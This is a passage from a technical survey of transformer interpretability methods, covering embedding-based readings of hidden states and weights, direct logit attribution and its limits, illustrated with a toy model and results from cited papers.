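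The logits from W_mix are weighted averages of the logits from the two matrices. If both use the same normalisation, the probability of a token is proportional to q_l^(1−l/L) × p_l^(l/L), so a token with a very low probability under either matrix is also unlikely under the mixture. In the toy example, W_E decodes the state after attention, (−1, 0), as "mat" and W_U decodes it as "cat", each with 67% probability. An equal mixture gives "mat" 51% and "cat" 31%. The two rows for "cat" cancel in this mixture, so "cat" gets a logit of zero for any state.

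Brunello and colleagues state that in models with separate matrices, such as Mistral and Llama, early layers tend to be much more interpretable through W_E and later layers more meaningful through W_U. They present this as a consequence of the matrices being different, but the difference alone does not imply it, because the first few layers could quickly move the states away from the input embeddings. They also observed that input and output token embeddings often coexist at all depths, and that the output token can have a high probability from the first layers. In such cases, the depth-weighted mixture would hide the output token in early layers and the input token in later ones.

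For this reason the tool also has a decoder that compares both readings and displays the token with the higher probability. This avoids the cancellation, but the result depends on the scale of each matrix. Longer rows produce larger logits and more extreme probabilities, so the decoder will tend to display the token from the matrix with longer rows, even if its match is no better.

The tool can also use token embeddings to edit a state. Given embeddings e_old and e_new, both scaled to length 1, it replaces h with

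h + (h · e_old)(e_new − e_old)

In one example, Mistral 7B reversed the digits 13843234 as 43234381 instead of 43234831. Injecting the embedding of "8" before the first wrong digit changed the output to 432348313, which is the correct answer followed by an extra 3. The edit shows that the embedding's direction can influence the output, but it does not establish which decoder best describes the unedited state.

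### Comparing states with vectors from context

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared input and output readings layer by layer, using image patches instead of words. In their models, a vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small trained network maps that vector into the language model's input embedding space. The language model's weights stay fixed in the main experiments. An image patch has no row in W_E, so there is no single correct token to recover.

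Their own method compares a hidden state with other hidden states. They ran nearly three million short image descriptions through the language model and stored the words' hidden states at eight layers. They interpreted each image patch using the descriptions whose stored states had the highest cosine with the patch's state. For comparison, they also ranked tokens by cosine with W_E and by dot product with W_U. GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words from each method related to the patch or to the rest of the image. Its judgments matched the majority human label on 84.4% of the 1,020 examples that people had also labelled.

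Across 15 models and all the layers studied, the judge found an average of 68% of patches interpretable with the stored vectors, 32% with W_E and 24% with W_U. The results by layer partly support the claim behind *InTraVisTo*. In models built on OLMo-7B, W_E gave interpretable words for 34–62% of patches from the input layer onward, while W_U stayed below 25% in the lower layers and reached 60–80% near the end. But in models built on Qwen2-7B, W_E stayed below 20% at every layer. Starting with W_E is therefore a reasonable default only for some models. These results are for image patches, and words in a text may behave differently.

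The stored vectors may have done better partly because their descriptions are all about the contents of images and the judge saw whole words from them, whereas the words for W_E and W_U came from the full vocabulary, which includes word fragments. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of descriptions may influence their results. The gap also varied between models. For Molmo-72B, an existing vision-language model, W_E reached 70% and the stored vectors 78%.

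When an image contains written text, reading a hidden state with the output embeddings can give a different word from the one the state contains. On a patch showing the word "couch", the stored vectors gave "couch", while W_U gave "potato", a plausible next word. A tuned lens did no better than W_U on image patches, which makes sense because its training also targets the next-token prediction.

Even at the input, patches tended to be closest to the stored vectors of words in context from middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. In one Qwen2 model, the closest vectors came from layer 16 at every depth. Patches enter the model in the same place as rows of W_E, but they already resemble states that the language model normally reaches only after several layers.

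## Reading the weights in terms of tokens

One can multiply the two embedding matrices with a model's weights as well as with its hidden states. Multiplying a weight matrix by W_E on its input side and W_U on its output side gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry measures how strongly one token acts on another through that matrix, and computing it doesn't require running the model.

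### The direct path

The simplest table has no weight matrix in the middle. Because h_0 is one of the terms in the residual sum, the embedding of the current token adds its own amount to the final logits, whatever the layers do. For all tokens at once, these amounts are

W_U W_Eᵀ

where column t lists what token t adds to the logit of each possible next token. In the toy model, the table is as follows.

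| Next token | After "cat" | After "sat" | After "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| sat | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| mat | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The "cat" column is the logit lens reading of h_0, before the softmax. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every logit in a column leaves its probabilities unchanged.

Elhage and colleagues point out that this product appears in the expanded formula of every transformer, including those with layers. In a model with layers, other components help predict how often each token follows another, and the direct path seems to cover mainly pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The product's largest entries therefore don't necessarily correspond to the most common pairs.

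GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so this table has about 2.5 billion entries and would take up 5 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. It contains no more information than the two matrices that produce it, and computing a single column takes only one matrix multiplication. The size is mainly a problem for human readers, who can look at only a tiny part of the table.

### What a head copies and where it attends

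Each attention head has four matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V reduce a hidden state from d numbers to a smaller number d_head, and W_O turns a vector of length d_head back into one of length d. If A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, the head adds

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V h_j

to the stream at position i. Apart from the attention shares, this is a linear function of the hidden states. If h_j is simply a token's embedding, the effect on the logits is A_ij times that token's column in the table

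W_U W_O W_V W_Eᵀ

This is the head's value path, often called its OV circuit. The shares come from a softmax over the scores h_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K h_j / √d_head. Both vectors in this formula are inputs to the head, so the table for its query-key path has W_E at both ends:

W_E W_Qᵀ W_K W_Eᵀ

Each row corresponds to a current token and each column to a token it might attend to. Here the softmax runs over the attended positions, so the meaningful comparisons are between entries in the same row.

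Suppose the toy model has one head with d_head = 1, W_V = (1, 0) and W_O = (−2, 0). For the input "cat", the head adds (−2, 0), as assumed earlier. Attending fully to "cat" raises the logit of "cat" by 2 and lowers that of "sat" by 2. Attending to "mat" has the opposite effect, and attending to "sat" has none. If W_Q = (0, 1) and W_K = (1, 0), the query-key scores for the current token "sat" are 1 for "cat", 0 for "sat" and −1 for "mat". In the text "cat sat", the second position therefore gives 73% of its attention to "cat", and the head raises the logit of "cat" by 1.46. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of pattern a skip-trigram, in which an earlier token and the current one together make a third more likely.

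*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* studies attention-only models with at most two layers and without biases or normalisation. In this setting, the logits of a one-layer model are exactly the direct path plus the value-path columns weighted by attention, so the tables describe the whole model. According to a summary, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, most of what the heads learn is copying. The value path raises the probability of the attended token, and the query-key path directs attention to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next.

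The eigenvalues of the value-path table M indicate whether a head copies tokens. If Mv = λv and λ is positive, then attending to the mixture of tokens v raises the logits of that same mixture. The table's rank is at most d_head, usually 64 or 128, and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the small matrix W_V W_Eᵀ W_U W_O, so we can find them without computing the full table. A positive eigenvalue indicates copying on balance but does not guarantee it for each token. For example, the toy head's only nonzero eigenvalue is 2, but the head copies only "cat". The heads that Elhage and colleagues suspect of deleting information have large negative eigenvalues in W_O W_V and attend mainly to the current token.

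### What triggers a neuron and what it promotes

Elhage and colleagues had much less success with feed-forward sublayers. These consist of neurons, each with two vectors of length d. Leaving out biases, the sublayer's output is

f = Σ_i g(k_i · h) v_i

where g is the nonlinear function. The key k_i determines how strongly a hidden state activates the neuron, and the value v_i is what the neuron then adds to the stream. One can read the key as W_E k_i, which scores the tokens whose embeddings would activate the neuron, and the value as W_U v_i, which scores the tokens it promotes.

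Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, used the output embeddings to interpret only the values. They interpreted the keys by searching the training data, which provided a check independent of the embeddings. Their 16-layer model, trained on Wikipedia articles, has 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 10 neurons from each layer and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing found at least one recurring pattern for each of the 160 keys, and 65–80% of the retrieved texts fitted some pattern. In layers 1–9 the texts often shared just their last word, such as "substitutes". In higher layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

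They then multiplied each value by the output embeddings and compared its top token with the word that followed the text that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1–10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens. The test was strict because it allowed only one token and one text per neuron. They also checked 50 texts for each of the 100 values with the most confident readings, and 46 of these values matched at least once. One value in layer 15 promoted "part", which was the next word in 92% of the texts that most activated its key, including one ending "in large". For a value in layer 13 that promoted "extratropical", the figure was 4%.

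Agreement may be near zero in the lower layers because those neurons don't promote next words, or because they do so in directions that W_U does not fit. Geva and colleagues assume that all layers share one embedding space, which they call a naive assumption, and they leave open which explanation is right.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) found that individual values often promote tokens that belong to a recognisable concept. Geva and colleagues used this finding to control GPT-2's predictions and reduced the toxicity of its text by almost 50%. This is stronger evidence than a list of related words, because it connects the readings to a change in behaviour.

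A neuron's list does not describe what its whole sublayer does. In the 2020 experiments, a typical input activated 10–50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least about 68% of cases the top token of their combined output was not the top token of any single neuron. Adding vectors can easily have this effect. If two values give three tokens the logits (5, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 5), their sum is (5, 8, 5), so the second token becomes the top token even though it was not the top token of either value.

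The sign of a neuron's activation also affects which tokens it promotes. In the 2020 model, the output of g is never negative, so an active neuron always promotes the tokens at the top of its list. Zhang and colleagues note that many modern models use gated feed-forward sublayers such as SwiGLU, which add another matrix on the input side. In these sublayers, a neuron's activation is the product of two factors and can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list.

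### Which matrix suits which weight

The formulas suggest using W_E to interpret weights that take input from the stream (W_Q, W_K, W_V and the feed-forward keys) and W_U to interpret those that add to it (W_O and the feed-forward values). The choice matters a great deal in untied models because a token's rows in the two matrices are nearly orthogonal, as the previous section showed. Suppose the toy model's feed-forward sublayer has a single neuron with the key (−1, 0), the value (2, 2) and an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero.

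| Vector | Matrix | cat | sat | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key (−1, 0) | W_E | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key (−1, 0) | W_U | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Value (2, 2) | W_E | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Value (2, 2) | W_U | −2 | 4 | 2 |

The rule is right that this neuron promotes "sat" but wrong that "mat" triggers it, because the attention head changes each token's vector before it reaches the neuron. The head changes the vector for "cat" from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), which activates the neuron, and the vector for "mat" from (−1, −1) to (1, −1), which does not. With one-token inputs, the neuron responds only to "cat", the token with the lowest score under W_E.

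Reading the key with W_U gives "cat" because the head has just raised the logit of "cat" and the neuron responds to that prediction. Even a key in the first layer can therefore respond to something other than an input embedding. This doesn't show that W_U is generally the better choice for keys. In later layers, W_E may still suit a weight that responds to the current token, while W_U suits one that responds to the emerging prediction. A tied model uses the same matrix for both, so there is no choice to make, but a key that matches "cat" may still respond to either the current token or the prediction.

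The problem gets worse with depth. Ferrando and colleagues write out a simplified two-layer model in which a second-layer head also receives what a first-layer head has added. Besides its own value path, the expansion then contains the path through both heads,

W_U W_OV² W_OV¹ W_Eᵀ

where W_OV stands for W_O W_V and the superscripts number the layers. A head's own table omits all such combinations. In GPT-2 medium, which has 16 heads per layer, the input to a third-layer head already splits into 17² = 289 terms from attention alone. The feed-forward sublayers cannot be expanded in this way at all, because they are nonlinear.

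Some weights may also have little to do with input or output tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models both embedding matrices are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. One layer can use the remaining dimensions to pass information to another. If a value serves only to activate a neuron several layers later, its token scores may all be close to zero, but sorting them will still produce a list of top tokens.

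### Projecting every weight of GPT-2

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to all attention and feed-forward weights, mostly in GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so one matrix W serves at both ends. Their argument begins with the dot product of a key and a hidden state, which can be rewritten as a product of two lists of token scores:

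k · h = (W′k) · (Wh)

This holds for any |V| by d matrix W′ with WᵀW′ = I, such as W(WᵀW)⁻¹, the transpose of the pseudo-inverse of W. If the scores Wh describe the state meaningfully, W′k should describe the key meaningfully too.

In practice they used W in place of W′, so the equation no longer holds. With the toy matrix W_E as W, the key (−1, 0) and the state (−1, 0) have a dot product of 1. Both get the token scores −1, 0 and 1, and the dot product of those scores is 2. Using W′ for the key gives it the scores −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which produce the correct dot product of 1 but are the same for "sat" and "mat".

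They chose W over the pseudo-inverse because people read only the top of a list. To test the choice, they drew 300 random vectors, kept only 1,000 token scores for each vector in a pair, and compared the product of the shortened lists with the true dot product. The average cosine similarity was 0.83 with W and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. With short lists, W was also better for feed-forward values, but the two did about equally well on actual hidden states. With much longer lists, the pseudo-inverse was better. The test supports W for producing short lists, but it does not show that the model's computation consists of interactions between tokens.

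Many of the lists are striking. One head in layer 19 links first letters to word endings, such as "R" with "senal" and "W" with "nesday". A head in layer 20 links "under" with "regime" and "on" with "behalf". But Dar and colleagues chose these heads by hand from 384, and they show only 50 pairs for each, about two in every hundred million entries. For some heads they left out pairs of identical tokens, which would hide copying. They also took the largest entries from the whole table. An entry can be large because its entire column is, and an increase shared by the whole column has no effect on the probabilities.

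The feed-forward examples are also selective. Dar and colleagues drew them at random from the key-value pairs whose top 100 tokens overlap by at least 15%, which is only about 5% of all pairs. Matching keys and values did overlap more than shuffled ones on average, so they are related, but the relation will be less clear in a typical neuron than in these examples.

In one test that did not rely on anyone's judgement of the lists, the researchers projected the weights of two BERT models, trained from different random seeds, into token scores and matched the layers whose scores correlated best. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model, whereas matches based on the unprojected weights looked random. This shows that the projections preserve information specific to each layer, but not that the top tokens describe a weight's function, because the correlations use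 the scores of the entire vocabulary.

In a more demanding test, Dar and colleagues used token scores to translate hidden states from GPT-2 medium into the axes of the smaller GPT-2. They then fed the translated states into the last three layers of the smaller model, which had been fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 3 of 11 runs, the combined model reached about 70% accuracy without further training, and the other runs did not clearly exceed the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers projected the weight changes from fine-tuning onto tokens, they often found words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence" in the feed-forward keys and in W_Q, W_K and W_V, but not in W_O or the feed-forward values. This is surprising because the outputs of W_O and the feed-forward values go directly into the stream, so reading these weights with W_U seems most natural.

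### How GPT-2's first layer joins word pieces

The first attention sublayer is the best place for a token table, because its inputs contain only embeddings. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) analysed this sublayer in the smallest GPT-2, without running the model, to find out whether it helps to rejoin words that the tokenizer has split, such as "sapiens" (split into "sap" and "iens").

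GPT-2 adds a vector p for the position to each token's embedding e, and LayerNorm then divides the sum by its standard deviation σ. After folding the linear parts of LayerNorm into the attention weights, one can write the score between a current position i and an attended position j as

s_ij = (e_i + p_i)ᵀ M (e_j + p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + b · (e_j + p_j) / σ_j

where M is the folded version of W_Qᵀ W_K, and b comes from the bias of the query. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, e_iᵀ M e_j / (σ_i σ_j), is the query-key table with normalisation included.

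For the current token "iens", head 7 scored "sap" and "Al" highest of all 50,257 tokens, which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", its top tokens included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". To avoid relying on selected examples, Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's scores rank pairs that are frequent in a large web corpus above other pairs. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Averaged over all current tokens, head 7 reached 0.88 and head 11 reached 0.81, while heads 1 and 5 scored only 0.40 and 0.29. Head 1 mostly gives its highest scores to the current token, which doesn't help join different pieces.

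Joining pieces also requires attention to nearby positions. The terms that contain only position vectors predicted a preference for these positions, and head 7's attention from position 500 in real texts followed a similar pattern. Head 1 deviated from the prediction because its preference for identical tokens outweighed the effect of position.

Their analysis also shows that ignoring normalisation distorts the scores in a table. Dar and colleagues argued that it could be left out of the weights because it changes only a vector's size, not its direction. That is harmless when ranking tokens against a single vector, but in a table every token has its own σ. Rare tokens in GPT-2 tend to have embeddings with higher variance (the rank correlation between variance and frequency is −0.63), so a table without normalisation exaggerates their scores relative to those of common tokens.

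Normalisation also affects attention to the first token, because the position vector there has an exceptionally high variance. Negative scores for that token are divided by a larger number, which brings them closer to zero and gives the token more attention than it would otherwise get. A table of token pairs leaves out the bias term, which in head 7 favours rare tokens regardless of the current token and has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency.

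This is the most careful of the weight-only studies, but it depends on features of GPT-2. Models with rotary position encoding have no position vectors to separate out, and Kamoda and colleagues note that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no bias terms. They do not explain how the model avoids joining tokens that are already complete words.

### The main axes of the output matrix

W_U always takes the normalised last state as its input, so interpreting it in terms of tokens requires no assumption about earlier layers. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applied singular value decomposition to W_U. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states and gives each one a singular value, which measures its strength, and a list of token scores. When a state points along one of these directions, its logits are that list multiplied by the singular value.

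Miyashita examined the 30 strongest directions in each of three models and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each direction. A coherence score measured how tightly those tokens cluster by taking the average cosine between their output embeddings.

| Model | First singular value ÷ second | Highest coherence | Tokens in that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.9 | 0.30 | Punctuation and common words |
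| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8 | 0.88 | Old English spellings |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.9 | 0.64 | Korean characters |

The Gemma cluster contains words such as "itself" and "house" printed with the long s used before the nineteenth century. Miyashita infers that Gemma's training data include many digitised old books, which is plausible but untested. The coherence figures are unreliable. The first direction of GPT-OSS-120B scores 0.30 in the main text but 0.41 in the appendix, and two other Qwen directions score 0.66, above the stated maximum. Miyashita withheld the detailed token lists for Qwen because several clusters contained vocabulary judged unfit for publication. Researchers can request the lists, or rerun the short analysis on the public models, to check the claim that these clusters remain after instruction tuning.

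Reading only the top of each list can also be misleading, because the decomposition determines each direction only up to its sign. The top and bottom of a list are therefore interchangeable. In the toy model, the second direction of W_U gives "cat" and "mat" −0.71 each and "sat" zero, so the top token is "sat", the only token whose logit this direction does not affect. With the opposite sign, which is equally valid, the top tokens are "cat" and "mat".

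The strongest direction is especially easy to misinterpret. If all rows of W_U share a large component, that component can dominate the strongest direction even though it barely affects the probabilities. Subtracting the average row first would remove it, but the published code does not do this.

The part of the study closest to the model's behaviour is a search for glitch tokens, which cause erratic output when they appear in a prompt. Miyashita added up the absolute sizes of each token's components along all directions and flagged the tokens with the lowest totals. In GPT-OSS-120B, this method flagged 9,819 tokens, or 4.9% of the vocabulary, including one Chinese token that users had already reported as a glitch. One known case among nearly ten thousand candidates is weak evidence that the method works, and Miyashita has not yet compared the flagged tokens with labelled sets of glitch tokens.

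## Tracing a prediction to individual components

A token table shows how a weight matrix would act on any token, but not how much the matrix contributed to a particular prediction. Direct logit attribution measures that contribution by running the model on a text and splitting the resulting logits into parts, one for each component. The technique goes back to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2021, and researchers still use it regularly.

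### Splitting a logit into a sum

Write u_t for token t's row of W_U, with the learned scales of the final normalisation merged into it, and s for the root mean square of h_L. Since h_L is a sum, the token's logit is a sum of dot products:

z_t = (u_t · h_0 + u_t · a_1 + u_t · f_1 + … + u_t · a_L + u_t · f_L) / s

Each term is the direct contribution of one component. With LayerNorm, we first subtract the mean of each component's coordinates from that component. The learned offset also adds a constant that doesn't come from any component.

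The attention terms can be split further by head and attended position. If x_j is the normalised state at position j, a head's contribution from that position is A_ij u_t · W_O W_V x_j / s. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums these contributions over spans of the prompt to compare how much two sources of text contribute to the next token. A feed-forward sublayer can be split into neurons in the same way. The weights alone give a neuron's list of tokens, and running the model adds the size and sign of its activation.

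In the toy model, without normalisation and with the layer split as before, the contributions are as follows.

| Component | cat | sat | mat | sat minus mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention, (−2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Feed-forward, (2, 2) | −2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total, (1, 2) | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The logit of "sat" is 3, of which 1 comes from the embedding and 2 from the layer as a whole. Although the layer contributes more to this logit, it also adds 2 to the logit of "mat", so the lead of "sat" over "mat" comes entirely from the embedding.

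### Why differences between logits are the better measure

Because the softmax ignores shared amounts, a component can raise a token's logit a great deal without making the token more probable. The difference between two logits doesn't have this problem, because it equals the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens:

z_a − z_b = ln(p(a) / p(b))

A component's contribution to the difference is the dot product of its output with u_a − u_b, divided by s. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by this dot product but cautions that the scores may not add up to the effect of actually changing the heads.

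How much each component contributes depends on the token chosen for comparison. "Sat" scores 4 higher than "cat", and the embedding and the layer contribute 2 each. So the layer helps explain why the model prefers "sat" to "cat", but not why it prefers "sat" to "mat".

With more than two candidates, one can subtract an average. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and subtracted the mean contribution to the four letters A, B, C and D. This isolates the choice between the letters, but misses components that raise all four letters above the rest of the vocabulary. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would have revealed those components too.

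### What holding the scale fixed leaves out

The formula divides every contribution by the same s, although s depends on all the components. Suppose the toy model ends with RMSNorm, so that s is 1.58. The embedding's contribution to "sat" is then 0.63. If we subtract the embedding from h_1 and normalise again, s falls to 1.41 and the logit of "sat" drops by only 0.48. The logit of "mat" rises by 0.15, even though the embedding's dot product with the row for "mat" is zero.

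Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every attention head of the smallest GPT-2. They compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect,

W_U Norm(h_L) − W_U Norm(h_L − c)

where c is the head's output. On 1,000 sequences, the average error for the correct token was 49% of the average size of the true effect. They also fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 in which a constant replaces the division by the standard deviation. In these models the error is zero, as it must be when the final step is linear.

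The 49% error applies to single logits. A change in s multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so the error in the difference between two tokens' logits may well be smaller. In the toy example, both methods give 0.63 for the embedding's effect on the logit of "sat" minus that of "mat". Lieberum and colleagues also found that changing a single component in Chinchilla usually had little effect on the final scale, though they warn that this may not hold for the last few layers.

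Some neurons act mainly through the LayerNorm scale. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 medium. These neurons have large weights and shift all logits by about the same amount, so attribution to a logit difference would assign them almost no effect. Fixing each one at its average activation still increased the original model's loss, but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

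### Decoding what a sublayer adds

Instead of tracking one token, we can decode a sublayer's output into the whole vocabulary, as the logit lens does with the running state. An influential example is *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). Older word embeddings could complete analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. For example, "Warsaw" minus "Poland" plus "China" gave a vector close to "Beijing". Merullo and colleagues looked for a similar operation inside GPT-2 medium on three tasks: naming a country's capital, capitalising a colour word and putting a verb into the past tense.

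For a prompt asking for the capital of Poland, the logit lens gave "Poland" at layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. The switch occurred when the feed-forward sublayer of layer 19 added its output. The researchers saved that output vector and used it to replace the outputs of the feed-forward sublayers in layers 18 to 23 while the model processed texts unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. They did the same with one saved vector for each of the other tasks.

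| Task | Intended word became the top token | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capitalising | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

The success rates were modest, but the intended word usually moved up in the ranking. On average, capitals rose from about tenth to third place. Adding a single vector from the Poland example could turn "China" into "Beijing". Leaving aside normalisation and later sublayers, adding a given vector changes a token's logit by the same amount in every context. The vector must therefore promote capitals in general rather than just "Warsaw", and the state it is added to must already favour Beijing over other capitals.

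These 2023 results have limits. Replacing six sublayers also removes whatever they would normally have added. In GPT-J, a larger model, capitalising worked well but the other two tasks gave weaker results. The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations, and only when the answer was not in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 feed-forward sublayers from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. Accuracy on the colour task fell by 73 percentage points, to 1%, when the model had to capitalise the word itself, but by only 17 points when it could copy the word unchanged from the prompt.

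*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) extends this kind of decoding to a graph of the whole model. Each node is a hidden state or a small group of neurons, labelled with its top token, and the edges show how vectors combine. To keep the graph readable, it includes only the edges with the highest attention or activation scores. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the two largest heads in one attention sublayer decode to "Yamato" and "cities". The probability of "Tokyo" rises from below 1% in the sublayer's input to 25% in its output.

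Katz and Belinkov also checked which vectors it makes sense to decode. On 100 factual prompts, they compared the top 50 tokens decoded from each head with those decoded from the attention sublayer's output. The lists overlapped little when they decoded a head's vector before multiplying it by W_O, but much more when they decoded it afterwards, especially in deeper layers. This is expected because a head's vector is in the residual stream's basis only after that multiplication.

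Unlike attribution, decoding an update loses the vector's size, because normalisation removes it. In the toy model with RMSNorm, (2, 2) and (0.02, 0.02) have identical readings, though one is a hundred times as large. One of Katz and Belinkov's examples shows the consequence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the output of the attention sublayer in layer 10 of the smallest GPT-2 decodes to "John", with "Mary" at about 2%. After that output is added to the stream, "Mary" has a probability of almost 93%. Pruning edges by activation score has a related weakness, since a strongly active neuron may hardly affect the tokens in question.

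### From components back to words in the prompt

Attributing a prediction to components doesn't show which words in the prompt were responsible. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for finding them, called ALTI-Logit. It divides what each attention sublayer adds to a logit among the attended positions. By the middle layers, the state at a position also contains information from earlier tokens, so the method estimates each input token's share of every state and divides that position's contribution in proportion. If two positions contribute 10 and 4 to a logit, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, then "upon" receives 5 + 1 = 6.

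After "A report about the Impressionists", the smallest GPT-2 model gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than that of "have". ALTI-Logit attributes this difference mainly to "report", the singular noun that determines the verb, even though the plural "Impressionists" is closer. Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on sentence pairs in which grammar determines the relevant word, and it ranked that word higher than gradient-based and word-deletion methods did. The method did about as well without the estimated shares, except when the relevant word was far from the prediction.

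The test measures agreement with grammar, but a model could produce the right verb form in some other way. The shares are also approximations. The method divides only the contributions of attention among the words and leaves those of the feed-forward sublayers unassigned.

### Decoding gradients

A gradient with respect to a hidden state also has length d, so we can multiply it by W_U too. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, did this to examine how a training step stores new information. If y is the target token, and we ignore normalisation, the gradient of the loss for the last hidden state is

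∂ℒ/∂h_L = Σ_v p(v) u_v − u_y

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the final hidden state is a weighted sum of output embeddings. Only the target token's embedding has a negative coefficient, p(y) − 1, where p(y) is the probability the model gives the target. Decoding the gradient should therefore rank the target at or near the bottom of the vocabulary. Residual connections carry the same vector back to every earlier layer, where it becomes part of the gradient.

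The target should come last if the rows of W_U are similar in length and not too closely related, but it doesn't in the toy model when "mat" is the target after "cat". The gradient there is (0.71, −0.01), which gives "cat" the lowest score, −0.71, while "mat" scores −0.01.

The gradient of a weight matrix is too large to inspect row by row, but it has a simple structure. If a matrix W multiplies the input x_i at position i, and δ_i is the gradient of the loss for the resulting output, then

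∂ℒ/∂W = Σ_i δ_i x_iᵀ

For a prompt of n tokens, one needs to decode at most n vectors. In a feed-forward sublayer, a training step changes the keys by multiples of the inputs x_i and the values by multiples of the δ_i. It adds the current input to some keys and subtracts it from others, which changes how strongly the neurons respond to that input next time. It also moves the values towards the target token. Katz and colleagues call this "imprint and shift". When they edited a model to continue "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", the imprinted input decoded to "team".

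Readings of the gradient describe how the weights would change, so a word appearing in them is not evidence that the current prediction depends on that word. But the gradient accounts for every later layer, because backpropagation passes through all of them. The main objection to direct logit attribution is that it ignores the later layers.

### Effects through later layers

The toy model's attention head directly contributes −2 to the logit of "sat", but its total effect on that logit is +2 because it also activates the feed-forward neuron. Removing the head changes the state that reaches the neuron from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The neuron then stays inactive, the final state is (1, 0), and the logit of "sat" falls from 3 to 1. The head's direct contribution to the lead of "sat" over "mat" is also −2, but its total effect on that lead is zero.

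*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found a similar case in a Gemma model. Some late heads contribute nothing directly to the sign the model writes, but removing them changes that sign's lead because they act through later feed-forward sublayers. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 components accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter. They then measured each component's total effect by replacing its output with its output on a different question. The total effects followed the direct ones "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect because later heads use its output to find the correct letter. Replacing all 45 together nevertheless recovered nearly all of the model's performance,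 so attribution had found the components at the end of the computation.

An early defence of attribution, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), compared the decoded outputs of neurons with the direct effects found by changing those outputs during a run, and the results differed only in magnitude. Both methods leave out effects that pass through later layers, so their agreement shows only that attribution estimates direct effects reasonably well in that case. Measuring total effects requires following a change through the rest of the network, which the Jacobian lens does on average.

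### When a later component erases an earlier one

Elhage and colleagues had found only hints that later components cancel what earlier ones have added. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a width of 512. They measured how much of a vector b is present in a vector a with the projection ratio

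PR(a, b) = a · b / |b|²

In the toy model, the feed-forward output (2, 2) has a ratio of −1 to the attention output (−2, 0), so it erases that output completely. In GELU-4L, a head in the first layer added a vector that stayed almost intact through the second layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then together removed about 91% of it.

To test whether these heads respond to the vector, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the heads' value input. The ratio after the third layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the vector being present. The early head's contributions to the logits correlated at −0.70 with those of the erasing heads. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

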